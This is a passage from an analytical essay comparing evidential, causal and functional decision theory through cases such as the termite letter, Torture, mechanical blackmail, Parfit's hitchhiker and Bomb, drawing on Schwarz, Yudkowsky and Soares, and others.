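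Updateless EDT also needs the policies to be uninformative beforehand, and Demski constructed a case in which they aren't. A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. The robots use their preferences to calculate but can't inspect them, so the tickle defence is unavailable. Each robot also occasionally picks an act at random.

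If smoke-loving EDT robots smoked freely, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the list. So they smoke only slightly more often than they would if they chose at random. They become indifferent when 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers. Smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover, and not smoking is also worth −50, since half of all robots are on the list. A smoke-loving CDT robot smokes and loses nothing by doing so. Updateless choice doesn't help the EDT robot, because no earlier standpoint, from which it knew less, would be useful to it.

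Demski admits that a robot which can't inspect its own preferences is badly designed. One commenter on the post changed the payoffs and thought the CDT robot then went wrong instead, though another disagreed. So the case is weak evidence for CDT, but it does show that updateless EDT can still manage the news even though it refuses to pay for the termite letter.

### Whether the payers are better off

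The other kind of defence accepts that the EDT agent pays. Once she has the letter, she can point out that other recipients who paid lost $1,000 each, while those who refused lost $1,000,000 each. She can then argue that refusing is not the smarter choice, since it left people so much worse off.

Evidentialists have long put the same question to people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their argument is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", after the title of a 1981 paper by David Lewis, who defended taking both boxes. In the version that the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set out in 2012, people who take one box do better on average than people who take both, and everyone can see this in advance. A CDT agent is therefore committed to the option that foreseeably does worse.

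Ahmed and Price's argument predates the first version of the termite letter, so it has to be adapted. The adapted premise would be that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay do better on average than those who refuse. This is true, but the comparison now depends on which people one counts.

In Newcomb's problem, everyone who meets the predictor gets a pair of boxes, so there is only one group to look at. But the homeowners who receive the termite letter are a selected sample. Of the 1,000 homeowners in the earlier example, the defence is based on only the 500 who got letters. It leaves out 450 refusers with sound houses, who lost nothing, and 50 payers who lost $1,000,000 without warning. When all 1,000 are included, the refusers are better off on average.

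The evidentialist can reply that the homeowner is only using all of her evidence. She knows that she has received a letter, so she has no reason to care how people without letters are doing. This position is consistent, but a causal decision theorist will want to divide the group again, by whether the house has termites. Among people with sound houses, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose nothing, and among people with termites everyone loses $1,000,000. Isaacs and Levinstein describe causalists making the same move in Newcomb's problem. Among people who find only $1,000 in the room, those who take both boxes do better, as they do among people who also find the million.

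The defence shows that paying is best by EDT's own standard of comparison, but I don't think it shows more than that. The payers are better off only because their houses are sound, and the houses would have been sound even if they hadn't paid.

An evidentialist might also question whether the feeling that it is silly to pay should count as evidence. DiGiovanni (2026) makes a general argument for doubting such feelings in *how to not do decision theory backwards*. Suppose a friend plays a casino game whose odds he can't work out, explains that playing just seemed right, and then chooses his probabilities to fit that judgment. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make a similar mistake when they begin with a verdict about a case and look for a theory that agrees with it. A verdict is a claim that there are decisive reasons for an act, so it can only help us find those reasons and can't itself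 be one of them.

DiGiovanni applies this to the smoking lesion and to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Smoking seems obviously right in the smoking lesion, apparently because choosing isn't about managing the news. Cooperating with the copy also seems obviously right, but the reason for it looks like managing the news. DiGiovanni is prepared to embrace news management if the independent arguments for EDT are strong enough. By the same reasoning, one could accept that an EDT agent should pay on receiving the termite letter.

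This is a fair warning against treating the letter as an instant refutation. But the critics can support their verdict with a reason. DiGiovanni's own examples of reasons that need no further support include the principle that we should prefer an act if it would certainly cause better consequences. Refusing meets that condition, since it leaves the homeowner $1,000 richer whether or not she has termites. Evidentialists have to reject or restrict the principle, as they already do in Newcomb's problem, where it favors taking both boxes. The letter is therefore a further case against their view, but it doesn't introduce a new kind of objection.

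### Managing the news without a predictor

Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", referring to the bird's supposed habit of hiding its head to avoid seeing danger. Ahmed replies that this can mean several things. On his preferred definition, an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes one think everything is fantastic. An EDT agent has no reason to take the pill, because having taken it isn't evidence that anything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about the pill. They still think that EDT mismanages the news and that the termite letter supports this charge, but they offer a case called Torture that they consider better.

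John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes green to indicate heads or red to indicate tails, and it is 90% reliable. He has a decision to make only if he sees red, when he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it will certainly flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light.

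If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, he must be in one of two sequences:

- Red then red. He rigged the second flash, so only the first tells him anything, and the chance of torture is 90%.
- Green then red. Neither flash was rigged, and they cancel out, so the chance of torture is 50%.

Someone who pays can't see red then green, because he would have rigged the light after the first flash. If John pays, his confidence that he faces torture is between 50% and 90%, since he doesn't know which round he is in. That is better news than 90%, so an EDT agent who cares much more about avoiding torture than about a dollar or two will pay. CDT and FDT agents keep the money, because neither John's act nor the output of his decision procedure affects the coin.

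Isaacs and Levinstein distinguish this from cases where an EDT agent pays to avoid information that would lead her to choose badly later. For example, the experimenters in Newcomb's problem might offer to keep the opaque box's contents hidden for $1. An EDT agent accepts because she knows that she would take both boxes if she saw inside, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. She pays to keep herself from making that choice, whereas John has no later choice that paying could improve.

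The weak point in their calculation, which they acknowledge, is that it lets John learn about the coin from the fact that he is seeing red now. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, learning where or when you are can't change your opinion of what the world as a whole is like. If the thesis is right, John learns only that he sees red in at least one of the rounds. The chance of that is 59% whether or not he is someone who pays, since he can't rig the light until he has seen red. The chance that he sees red at least once and the coin landed tails is 49.5% in both cases. So he should be about 84% confident of torture whatever he does. Paying is then no longer evidence that there will be no torture, and an EDT agent who accepts the thesis won't pay.

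Most philosophers who work on such problems reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein don't rely on that. They use a trick from Michael Titelbaum that makes the thesis irrelevant. A second fair coin determines whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can never have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns that his world contains a dim red flash. This is information about the world as a whole, so even a believer in the thesis must use it. His chance of torture is now 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. That small difference is enough to make an EDT agent pay if he would give up even $61 to avoid torture.

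It is easiest to see where the improvement comes from by counting flashes. Take 200 prisoners whose coins land heads and tails equally often:

| | Prisoners who never pay | Prisoners who always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Number who face torture | 100 | 100 |
| Red flashes seen by those who face torture | 180 | 189 |
| Red flashes seen by those who go free | 20 | 29 |
| Share of red flashes that mean torture | 90% | 86.7% |
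| Total spent | $0 | $218 |

The captors torture the same number of people in each group. The payers only produce extra red flashes, which make each flash a slightly less reliable sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people about migraines and, for an extra fee, also sends random false alarms. Customers who had paid would find each warning less worrying, but they would have just as many migraines. An EDT agent wouldn't pay for future false alarms, but he would be glad to learn that he had already paid for them. In Torture, he pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

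This turns "Why ain'cha rich?" against EDT. Non-payers do better on average than payers, everyone can see this in advance, and an EDT agent still pays. An evidentialist could try averaging over red flashes instead of prisoners, just as she counted only the people with letters. But that move is harder to defend here, because John himself creates the extra flashes that improve the average.

Isaacs and Levinstein think Torture is a better case than the termite letter because John tampers with the signal directly and because it needs no exotic predictor, since John only has to predict himself. For readers who regard memory loss as a failure of rationality, they suggest using twins who are sure to choose alike. I think they are right that their case is stronger against plain EDT.

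It is less clearly stronger against an evidentialist who adds one of the repairs. They say that the tickle defence obviously can't help, since what matters is John's actual choice. But his choice in this round matters only because it is evidence about his choice in the other. If he could feel his inclination to pay and still hold back this once, holding back might be no evidence about the other round. They rule this out by assuming that he is certain to choose the same way in both rounds, much as the assumption of a perfect predictor rules it out in the termite letter. They also concede that requiring ratifiable choices would plausibly change what EDT recommends in Torture. Once John has decided to pay, he can expect to have done the same in the other round, and he would rather save this dollar. The same requirement makes the homeowner pay if the predictor forecasts the payment itself.

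## Working through a threat from an accurate predictor

CDT agents refuse to pay when they receive the termite letter because paying wouldn't change whether the house has termites. In mechanical blackmail, paying stops a program that would otherwise do $1,000,000 of damage, so both CDT and EDT agents pay. Anyone who thinks these agents should refuse needs a reason that doesn't depend on what the payment causes.

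In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, the secret incriminates both the blackmailer and his victim. His program automatically sends her a letter, and he can't stop it once it starts. He gains $1,000 if she pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so starting the program is worthwhile only if he is more than 99.9% sure that she will pay. He therefore needs to predict her reply first.

### Once the program is running

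A CDT agent who opens the letter takes it as given that the program is running. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. An EDT agent calculates the same losses by conditioning on the letter and on each reply. The theories agree because paying is evidence that the secret will stay hidden only through its effect on the program.

If the predictor is perfect, the letter reaches only people who will pay. A victim who fully trusts his forecasts can infer from the letter that she will pay, so paying is the only act EDT's formula can evaluate. If she has any doubt, the formula gives the ordinary figures for both acts, and she still pays.

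Before any letter comes, though, refusing is better, because a payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while a refuser never gets it and loses nothing. A blackmailer who knows his victim follows CDT or EDT can work out that she will pay, so he can safely threaten her.

Soares and Fallenstein's original case, Counterfactual Blackmail, has the same structure but a much larger demand. The researcher's virus would cost him and the automated stock trader at least $150 million each. It stays dormant for a day after he deploys it, then activates unless the trader has paid $100 million. A CDT trader that finds the virus in place pays, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. If it were the sort of trader that refused, the researcher wouldn't have deployed the virus.

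CDT and EDT agents can foresee all this. Before the blackmailer made his forecast, either agent would pay any amount below $1,000 for a device that forced her to refuse. But if he made a mistake and started the program anyway, she would then pay up to $999,000 to have the device removed.

Schwarz calls it standard lore that some situations favor irrational people. In his example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and considers blackmailing him. Donald could refuse and expose her, but his secret would come out too, so he is better off paying. Stormy knows this. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone.

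Schwarz proposes making an agent resist such threats by changing what it wants. If Donald were so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, CDT would tell him to refuse. In mechanical blackmail, the victim would have to value her revenge at more than $999,000. One commenter on Schwarz's post objects that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies, and that a good decision theory should find the right strategy for the goals the agent already has.

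### What an FDT agent imagines

An FDT agent who has received the letter refuses to pay. She considers what her decision procedure should output when it receives such a letter. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", he foresees that and doesn't start it, and she loses nothing.

As with the termite letter, she doesn't treat the demand's arrival as fixed when she compares the outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent should allow that she might have observed something different if her action were different.

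Schwarz points out that the value FDT assigns to refusing comes entirely from a scenario in which the victim doesn't refuse anything, because nobody has made a demand. That value therefore can't measure what would happen if she refused, in the ordinary sense of those words, because that would require a scenario in which she does refuse. He thinks FDT's defenders should say plainly that they evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it, even when the agent wouldn't perform the act under that supposition.

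According to MacDermott and colleagues, FDT combines updateless choice with a different notion of causality. Updateless choice alone is enough to make an agent refuse to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein say that an updateless version of CDT refuses.

Retro Blackmail is a variant designed to show that updateless CDT can still fail. The researcher has a copy of the trader's original code. Before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, the trader can rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. Rewriting would protect the trader, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code.

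The CDT trader declines to rewrite itself. It treats the copy the researcher is studying as independent of itself, because nothing it does now can affect that copy. If the copy would choose to rewrite itself, the trader is already safe. If the copy wouldn't, the virus is coming, and a trader that can't pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. A trader that was sure the copy wouldn't rewrite itself would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Updateless CDT also pays the researcher in this variant. An FDT trader refuses to pay, because it treats its own choice and the copy's as a single output.

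### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare these threats to a rescue. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, and an EDT agent would regard having paid as bad news. Both know this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. If the driver is equally accurate with both kinds of hitchhiker, the expected loss is $10,990 for those who would pay and $990,000 for those who would refuse.

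So paying isn't always what leaves an agent worse off. CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer and refuse to pay the driver, and they do badly in both cases because someone predicted what they would do.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem. The million corresponds to the rescue, and leaving the $1,000 behind corresponds to paying the driver. An FDT agent who sees a full box reasons that if her procedure's output were to take both boxes, she would probably be looking at an empty one, so she leaves the $1,000.

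| | Mechanical blackmail | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the predictor does | Starts the program if she would pay | Rescues her if she would pay | Fills the box if she would leave the $1,000 |
| Best policy beforehand | Refuse | Pay | Leave the $1,000 |
| What CDT and EDT agents do | Pay | Refuse | Take the $1,000 |
| Cost of following the best policy when the time comes | $999,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

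Yudkowsky and Soares say that some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they attribute the difference to how the stories are told. In Newcomb's problem the money is in plain view, while in the hitchhiker story the reader pictures a death in the desert and may feel that the hitchhiker owes the driver something. They don't think intuitions that depend on such details deserve much trust.

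A commenter on Schwarz's post thinks the framing of Newcomb's problem makes taking one box look better than it is, because the prize is huge and childhood stories warn against greed. The commenter proposes a duller version, which Schwarz restates. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday, and on Friday she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him return it. On Monday she had worked out what Fred should do on Friday according to FDT, and if the answer had been to keep the money, she would have given him only $10. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9, because $11 is better than $10. But Fred already has the $20 in his wallet, and this conclusion is much harder to accept than the conclusion that he should take a million dollars and leave $1,000 behind.

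The last row of the table shows another difference. The best policy usually requires hitchhikers to give up $1,000, while it hardly ever requires blackmail victims to give up anything, but when it does they lose $999,000. Someone could reasonably find the first sacrifice acceptable and the second absurd, although both policies do better on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares also defend these policies by arguing that CDT and EDT agents would commit to the best policy if they had advance notice. If that commitment is rational, they argue, it should also be rational to act as though one had made it. An FDT agent acts that way without needing a commitment.

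Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that people should bind themselves when they can do so before the prediction. But someone who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that makes no decisions, so binding herself can be rational even if freely making the same choice later is not. A blackmail victim would have been wise to buy a device that forced her to refuse. If she never bought one, she still has a choice to make, and paying $1,000 would end the threat.

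This is a good reply to the argument from commitments taken by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the argument gets its strength from a more basic claim, that agents who act this way end up with more utility. Whether these agents do depends on how one measures success, and Schwarz disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about that too.

### How accurate the blackmailer must be

So far the blackmailer has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that he sometimes takes a refuser for a payer and threatens her. Let e be the chance that he does this, d his demand and D the damage, and assume that he always threatens payers. A payer loses d. A refuser loses D whenever he makes the mistake, so her expected loss is e × D. Refusing is the better policy when

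e × D < d, or equivalently e < d / D

In mechanical blackmail, paying costs $1,000 and a carried-out threat costs $1,000,000, so the break-even error rate is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which a refuser expects to lose $900 and an FDT agent refuses. They then say she would pay if the error rate were "0.011%", but at that rate a refuser would expect to lose only $110, so she should still refuse. The figure appears to be a slip for 0.11%, at which she would expect to lose $1,100 by refusing and would be better off paying.

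If a million payers and a million refusers each face a blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate, the payers lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. He mistakenly threatens 900 of the refusers, who lose $1,000,000 each, or $900 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but their whole loss falls on 900 people, each of whom could have paid $1,000 instead.

The rule gives very different thresholds in different cases:

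| Case | Demand | Damage | FDT agent refuses if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| A $1 demand to avoid a $1,000,000 loss | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing is the better policy even if the researcher mistakes most refusers for payers. If he mistook 10% of them, a refuser would expect to lose $15 million, compared with $100 million for a payer. When the demand is small, however, refusing is worthwhile only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate.

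If he also misses some payers and threatens only a fraction r of them, a payer expects to lose r × d, and refusing is better when e / r is below d / D. The choice therefore depends on how much more often he threatens payers than refusers. If he ignores his predictions and threatens both equally often, e / r is 1 and an FDT agent pays any demand smaller than the damage. The chance of meeting a blackmailer makes no difference, because it multiplies both expected losses.

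An FDT agent's response to the termite letter doesn't depend on accuracy in this way. In Parfit's hitchhiker, she pays as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, because $1,000 is so little compared with her life. A small demand makes her policy depend on almost flawless prediction only in the blackmail cases.

### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Schwarz makes the demand very small so that the FDT agent's refusal looks as bad as possible. Someone has committed an indiscretion that will ruin her if it becomes public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but he doesn't see how that is relevant to someone who is already facing it.

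He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a person who follows FDT could end up in this position. He also stipulates that the victim is certain she will never be in a similar position again, so she can't be refusing in order to deter anyone else.

How reliable the blackmailer must be for an FDT agent to refuse depends on the cost of ruin, which Schwarz doesn't specify. If ruin costs $1,000,000, she refuses only when the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million. At an error rate of one in two million, she would lose $1 as a payer but only 50 cents on average as a refuser. The policy of refusing is therefore better on average, but it requires her to accept ruin if the blackmailer is wrong about her.

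A commenter on Schwarz's post accused him of a major mistake on this point. The commenter argued that if a threat would cost the victim $100,000, she should probably refuse to pay $99,000 but should probably pay $1, and that this is compatible with FDT, under which she can pay a fallible blackmailer whose demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that she may have to pay under FDT in some versions of the case, but that in another possible version the blackmailer is highly reliable, though not perfect, and under FDT she has to refuse.

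The break-even rule supports both of them. If the loss is $100,000 and the demand is $1, an FDT agent pays when the predictor's error rate is above one in 100,000, as it would be for any blackmailer she could realistically expect to meet. Below that rate she refuses, and one such case is enough for Schwarz's objection.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar objection with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor with a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion left a note explaining that she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if the person's decision procedure gave that answer, the predictor would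 almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb.

By the same rule, this policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. The *Critique* rejects the recommendation by appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs, its principle that someone who is certain what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. The blackmail victim is in nearly the same position, since she knows that paying will cost her $1 and that refusing will ruin her.

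A defender of FDT can answer that these cases select the one outcome in which a good policy fails. People don't conclude that insurance was a mistake because their house never burned down. But a homeowner can't take back the premium after a year without a fire, while the blackmail victim still has a choice and must deliberately give up $999,999 to follow a policy that was worth 50 cents.

### Whether she is deciding for someone who never exists

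Some defenders of FDT deny that the victim can be sure she has really received a blackmail letter. A reader of Schwarz's post quoted the LessWrong user dxu, who argues that an outcome can depend on "something that never actually happens". The blackmailer considers what the victim would do if she received his letter. If she would refuse to pay, he never sends it, and her receiving it is only something he imagined.

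A story about someone holding a letter could therefore describe a real victim or a hypothetical one. In dxu's view, her decision determines which. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is very likely a hypothetical victim whose refusal has protected the real one.

Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He thinks he sees what dxu probably means, but he doesn't agree that it is relevant to rational choice and finds no argument for that in the reply.

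An earlier commenter makes the point more carefully, for a blackmailer who can't be wrong. The letter then proves that the victim won't follow FDT, so the story of an FDT agent who receives it, refuses to pay and suffers for it is contradictory. The commenter argues that an impossible story can't count against a theory. Schwarz accepts that such a story is impossible with an infallible blackmailer, but the blackmailer in his own example is fallible.

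This answer seems right. Of the million refusers who faced the blackmailer with a 0.09% error rate, 900 got letters, and all of them are real. Their refusals didn't prevent the threats they received. The most each of them can say is that being a refuser had given her a 99.91% chance of never getting a letter. That is a reason to be glad of the disposition in general, but the break-even rule already includes it, and calling the victim hypothetical doesn't add another.

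The idea is more convincing if the blackmailer predicts his victim's choice by running a conscious simulation of her, as the predictor does in Neal's argument that even a CDT agent can have a reason to take one box. But a simulation doesn't always give her a reason to resist blackmail.

Suppose a CDT victim thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation, cares about the real victim either way, and expects her counterpart to pay. If she is the simulation, refusing will save the real victim $1,000. If she is the real victim, refusing will cost her an extra $999,000. The expected gain from refusing is $500 and the expected cost is $499,500, so she pays. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning favors taking one box, with an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected cost of $500. In Counterfactual Blackmail, it would lead a CDT trader to refuse, because the expected gain from refusing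 is $50 million and the expected cost is $25 million. With even odds, this reasoning favors refusing blackmail only if the demand is more than half the damage.

In mechanical blackmail, a CDT agent who might be a simulation can settle on either paying or refusing, depending on what she already expects to do. If the simulation is perfect and she is certain that she always refuses, then only the simulation ever sees the letter, so if she is reading it, she must be the simulation. She refuses because paying would make the blackmailer start the program against a real victim, who will refuse and lose $1,000,000.

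### Supposing what cannot happen

FDT also has to explain what a victim supposes when she imagines her procedure giving a different answer. If her procedure outputs "refuse" when the letter comes, it could not have output "pay", just as a working calculator could not have given a different sum. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) writes the procedure as a function f whose output for the problem x is b. To consider another act, c, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) were c, even though f(x) is b.

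*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the danger with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that cares only about money should take the $10. But suppose it reasons by formal logic and can prove that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement whose first half is false counts as true, so the agent can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. It compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5, as it had proved it would, and more thinking doesn't correct the mistake.

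A blackmail victim could fall into the same trap. If she could prove that her procedure outputs "pay", she could also prove that if it output "refuse", the blackmailer would start the program anyway. She would then pay for a bad reason. To refuse, she needs a way to suppose the false output "refuse" under which the blackmailer's forecast changes but almost nothing else does.

In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares argues that every theory has a problem of this kind. A deterministic agent will perform only one of the acts it considers, so all the others are in a sense impossible, and a theory has to specify which impossibilities the agent should imagine. He thinks CDT has the agent imagine the wrong ones, such as a perfect predictor making a mistake.

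Schwarz denies that CDT has this problem. A causal decision theorist who imagines taking one box can imagine a possible situation in which her decision procedure tells her to do so and she does, without supposing that any mathematical statement is false. Only FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, requires supposing this.

He has two further worries about such suppositions. The first is that while the victim supposes that her procedure gives the wrong output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false. Her degrees of belief then violate the laws of probability, and the expected utilities she calculates from them have no clear meaning. The second is that it is unclear how much else should change under the supposition. If supposing a different output for a demand of $1,000 also changes the output for a demand of $2,000, FDT could recommend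 an act in one situation because of the benefits of another act in a different situation.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that the laws of nature depend on mathematics. The closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 might have no atoms or blackmailers, so a victim who imagined it would learn nothing about whether to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical rather than philosophical difficulty. Mathematicians often reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were true or false, even though one of the two suppositions must be contradictory. An FDT agent's task is also narrower than reasoning about mathematical falsehoods in general, since she only has to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure gave a different output. People already do this fairly well when they notice someone is trying to predict them.

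The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent who doesn't yet know what she will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares also want FDT to work for an agent who is nearly certain of her choice, but a mathematician who has proved a theorem is much less comfortable reasoning about what would follow if it were false.

Schwarz suggests that the victim could avoid the difficulty by supposing that she is the kind of person who refuses in this situation. Such people could exist, so this supposition isn't contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. They reject it because the predictor has studied her actual procedure. To keep his forecast in line with her choice, she would still have to imagine that procedure behaving differently from how it does.

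Their objection is strong when the relevant copy of the procedure is somewhere else, as with an identical twin whose choice doesn't depend on anything the agent is or does. It is much weaker in mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer has studied the victim. If she had always been a different kind of person, he would have seen that and, by ordinary cause and effect, left the program alone. She can therefore reach FDT's verdict without supposing any false mathematics, as long as she is willing to ask, after the letter has arrived, what kind of person it is best to be. Schwarz thinks she should ask only what it is best to do.

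## Choosing a measure of success before calling a theory defective

Schwarz and the defenders of FDT disagree about what a blackmail victim should ask herself, so they measure success differently. Each side's agents do better by that side's measure. A critic has to decide which losses to compare before calling a theory defective because its followers lose money.

### Three ways to keep score

The narrowest measure counts only the results of the decision the agent now faces. Schwarz points out that, by this measure, someone who has already received a blackmail demand does far better with CDT than with FDT. In mechanical blackmail, she loses $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. For the termite letter, the result by this measure depends on whether one compares recipients with each other or holds the state of the house fixed.

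A wider measure scores a policy from before the sender acts, counting every situation the policy could lead to, including those in which no demand arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares use this measure when they judge agents by the average utility we should expect them to get if they face a problem repeatedly.

The widest measure is the total utility an agent gets over a lifetime in a particular environment. Schwarz says an engineer would ask about this total when designing an agent to collect as much utility as possible. The total depends on whom the agent meets. For example, she might meet ten senders who predict her reply and one who ignores predictions and writes to everyone, and be unable to tell them apart.

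The table gives the losses on each measure. It assumes a 10% chance of termites each time, perfect predictors in the termite letter, and predictors in mechanical blackmail who mistake 0.09% of refusers for payers.

| Measure | Termite letter, payer | Termite letter, refuser | Mechanical blackmail, payer | Mechanical blackmail, refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss among people who have received the demand | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
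| Loss that the reply itself causes | $1,000 | Nothing | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss from the policy before the sender acts | $100,900 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Expected loss over a lifetime with ten predictors and one sender who writes to everyone | $1,110,000 | $1,100,000 | $11,000 | $1,009,000 |

The complaint that payers lose money is much stronger in the termite letter than in mechanical blackmail, because paying looks good in the termite letter only in the top row, which compares a selected sample of homeowners. In mechanical blackmail, paying looks bad only in the row for policies.

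The bottom row also shows that the case for always refusing can be fragile. A refuser would have to meet more than 9,990 predicting blackmailers to make up for the damage done by one blackmailer who threatens everyone. This counts against a fixed habit of refusing rather than against FDT, since an FDT agent who knew how common each kind of blackmailer was would pay.

Some authors write their cases so that the lifetime measure can't apply. In Neal's statement of Newcomb's problem, participants care only about the money from a single episode and have no reason to influence later predictions. Schwarz stipulates something similar for his $1 blackmail case. In such cases, we have to choose between judging the decision at hand and judging the policy.

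CDT agents don't always do worse by that measure. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) models the predictor as running simulations of the agent, who doesn't know whether she is in one. With a suitable rule for dividing her belief among these possibilities, CDT can permit the policy that looked best beforehand.

### Fair problems

Success in a single problem is weak evidence for a decision theory. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) argues that the money EDT agents make in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalize. No theory succeeds in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. She would usually do badly, but she would get rich if a predictor rewarded exactly the people who follow that rule.

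Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) claim only that it does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and her payoff depends only on what she does or would do in that problem. Mechanical blackmail is fair because the blackmailer cares only whether his victim would pay, not what reasons she would have for paying. If a mind reader gave $1,000,000 to everyone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the problem would be unfair.

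Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. One obstacle is a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but the FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Intuitively, a CDT agent should face a copy of herself instead, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make such substitutions in general. They haven't found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, but they can't yet say formally what it means for a decision theory to be optimal.

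Schwarz objects that the whole dispute is over what "depends on" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. She could say the same about a victim whose blackmailer has already started his program. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he calls it "a very special and peculiar reading, tailored to FDT".

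In Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge, the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and nothing if he would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000 and people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes this case because the payoff depends on behavior in a different problem. Schwarz thinks the case is completely analogous to the original, since in each the demon rewards people for having a certain disposition.

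In the original problem, the demon predicts the choice the agent is about to make, while in the Revenge nothing the agent would do there affects the prediction. But a causal decision theorist thinks it is also too late to affect the prediction in the original problem, so this difference will matter only to someone who already judges policies.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the more general complaint that each theory wins by its own standard. CDT agents get the most utility causally and EDT agents get the most evidentially, so it begs the question to favor FDT because its agents get the most of whatever depends on their decision procedure. As one example, Bentham's Bulldog says that EDT agents end up healthier in the smoking lesion because they smoke less, but this is mistaken because smoking does no harm in that case.

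Like Schwarz, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it can be useful to be someone who would refuse, even though it is rational to pay once the demand has arrived. Bentham's Bulldog adds that anyone who rejects this distinction needs to give an argument. Someone who draws the distinction can coherently accept the policy row of the table and still recommend paying, so the row can't by itself show that CDT is defective.

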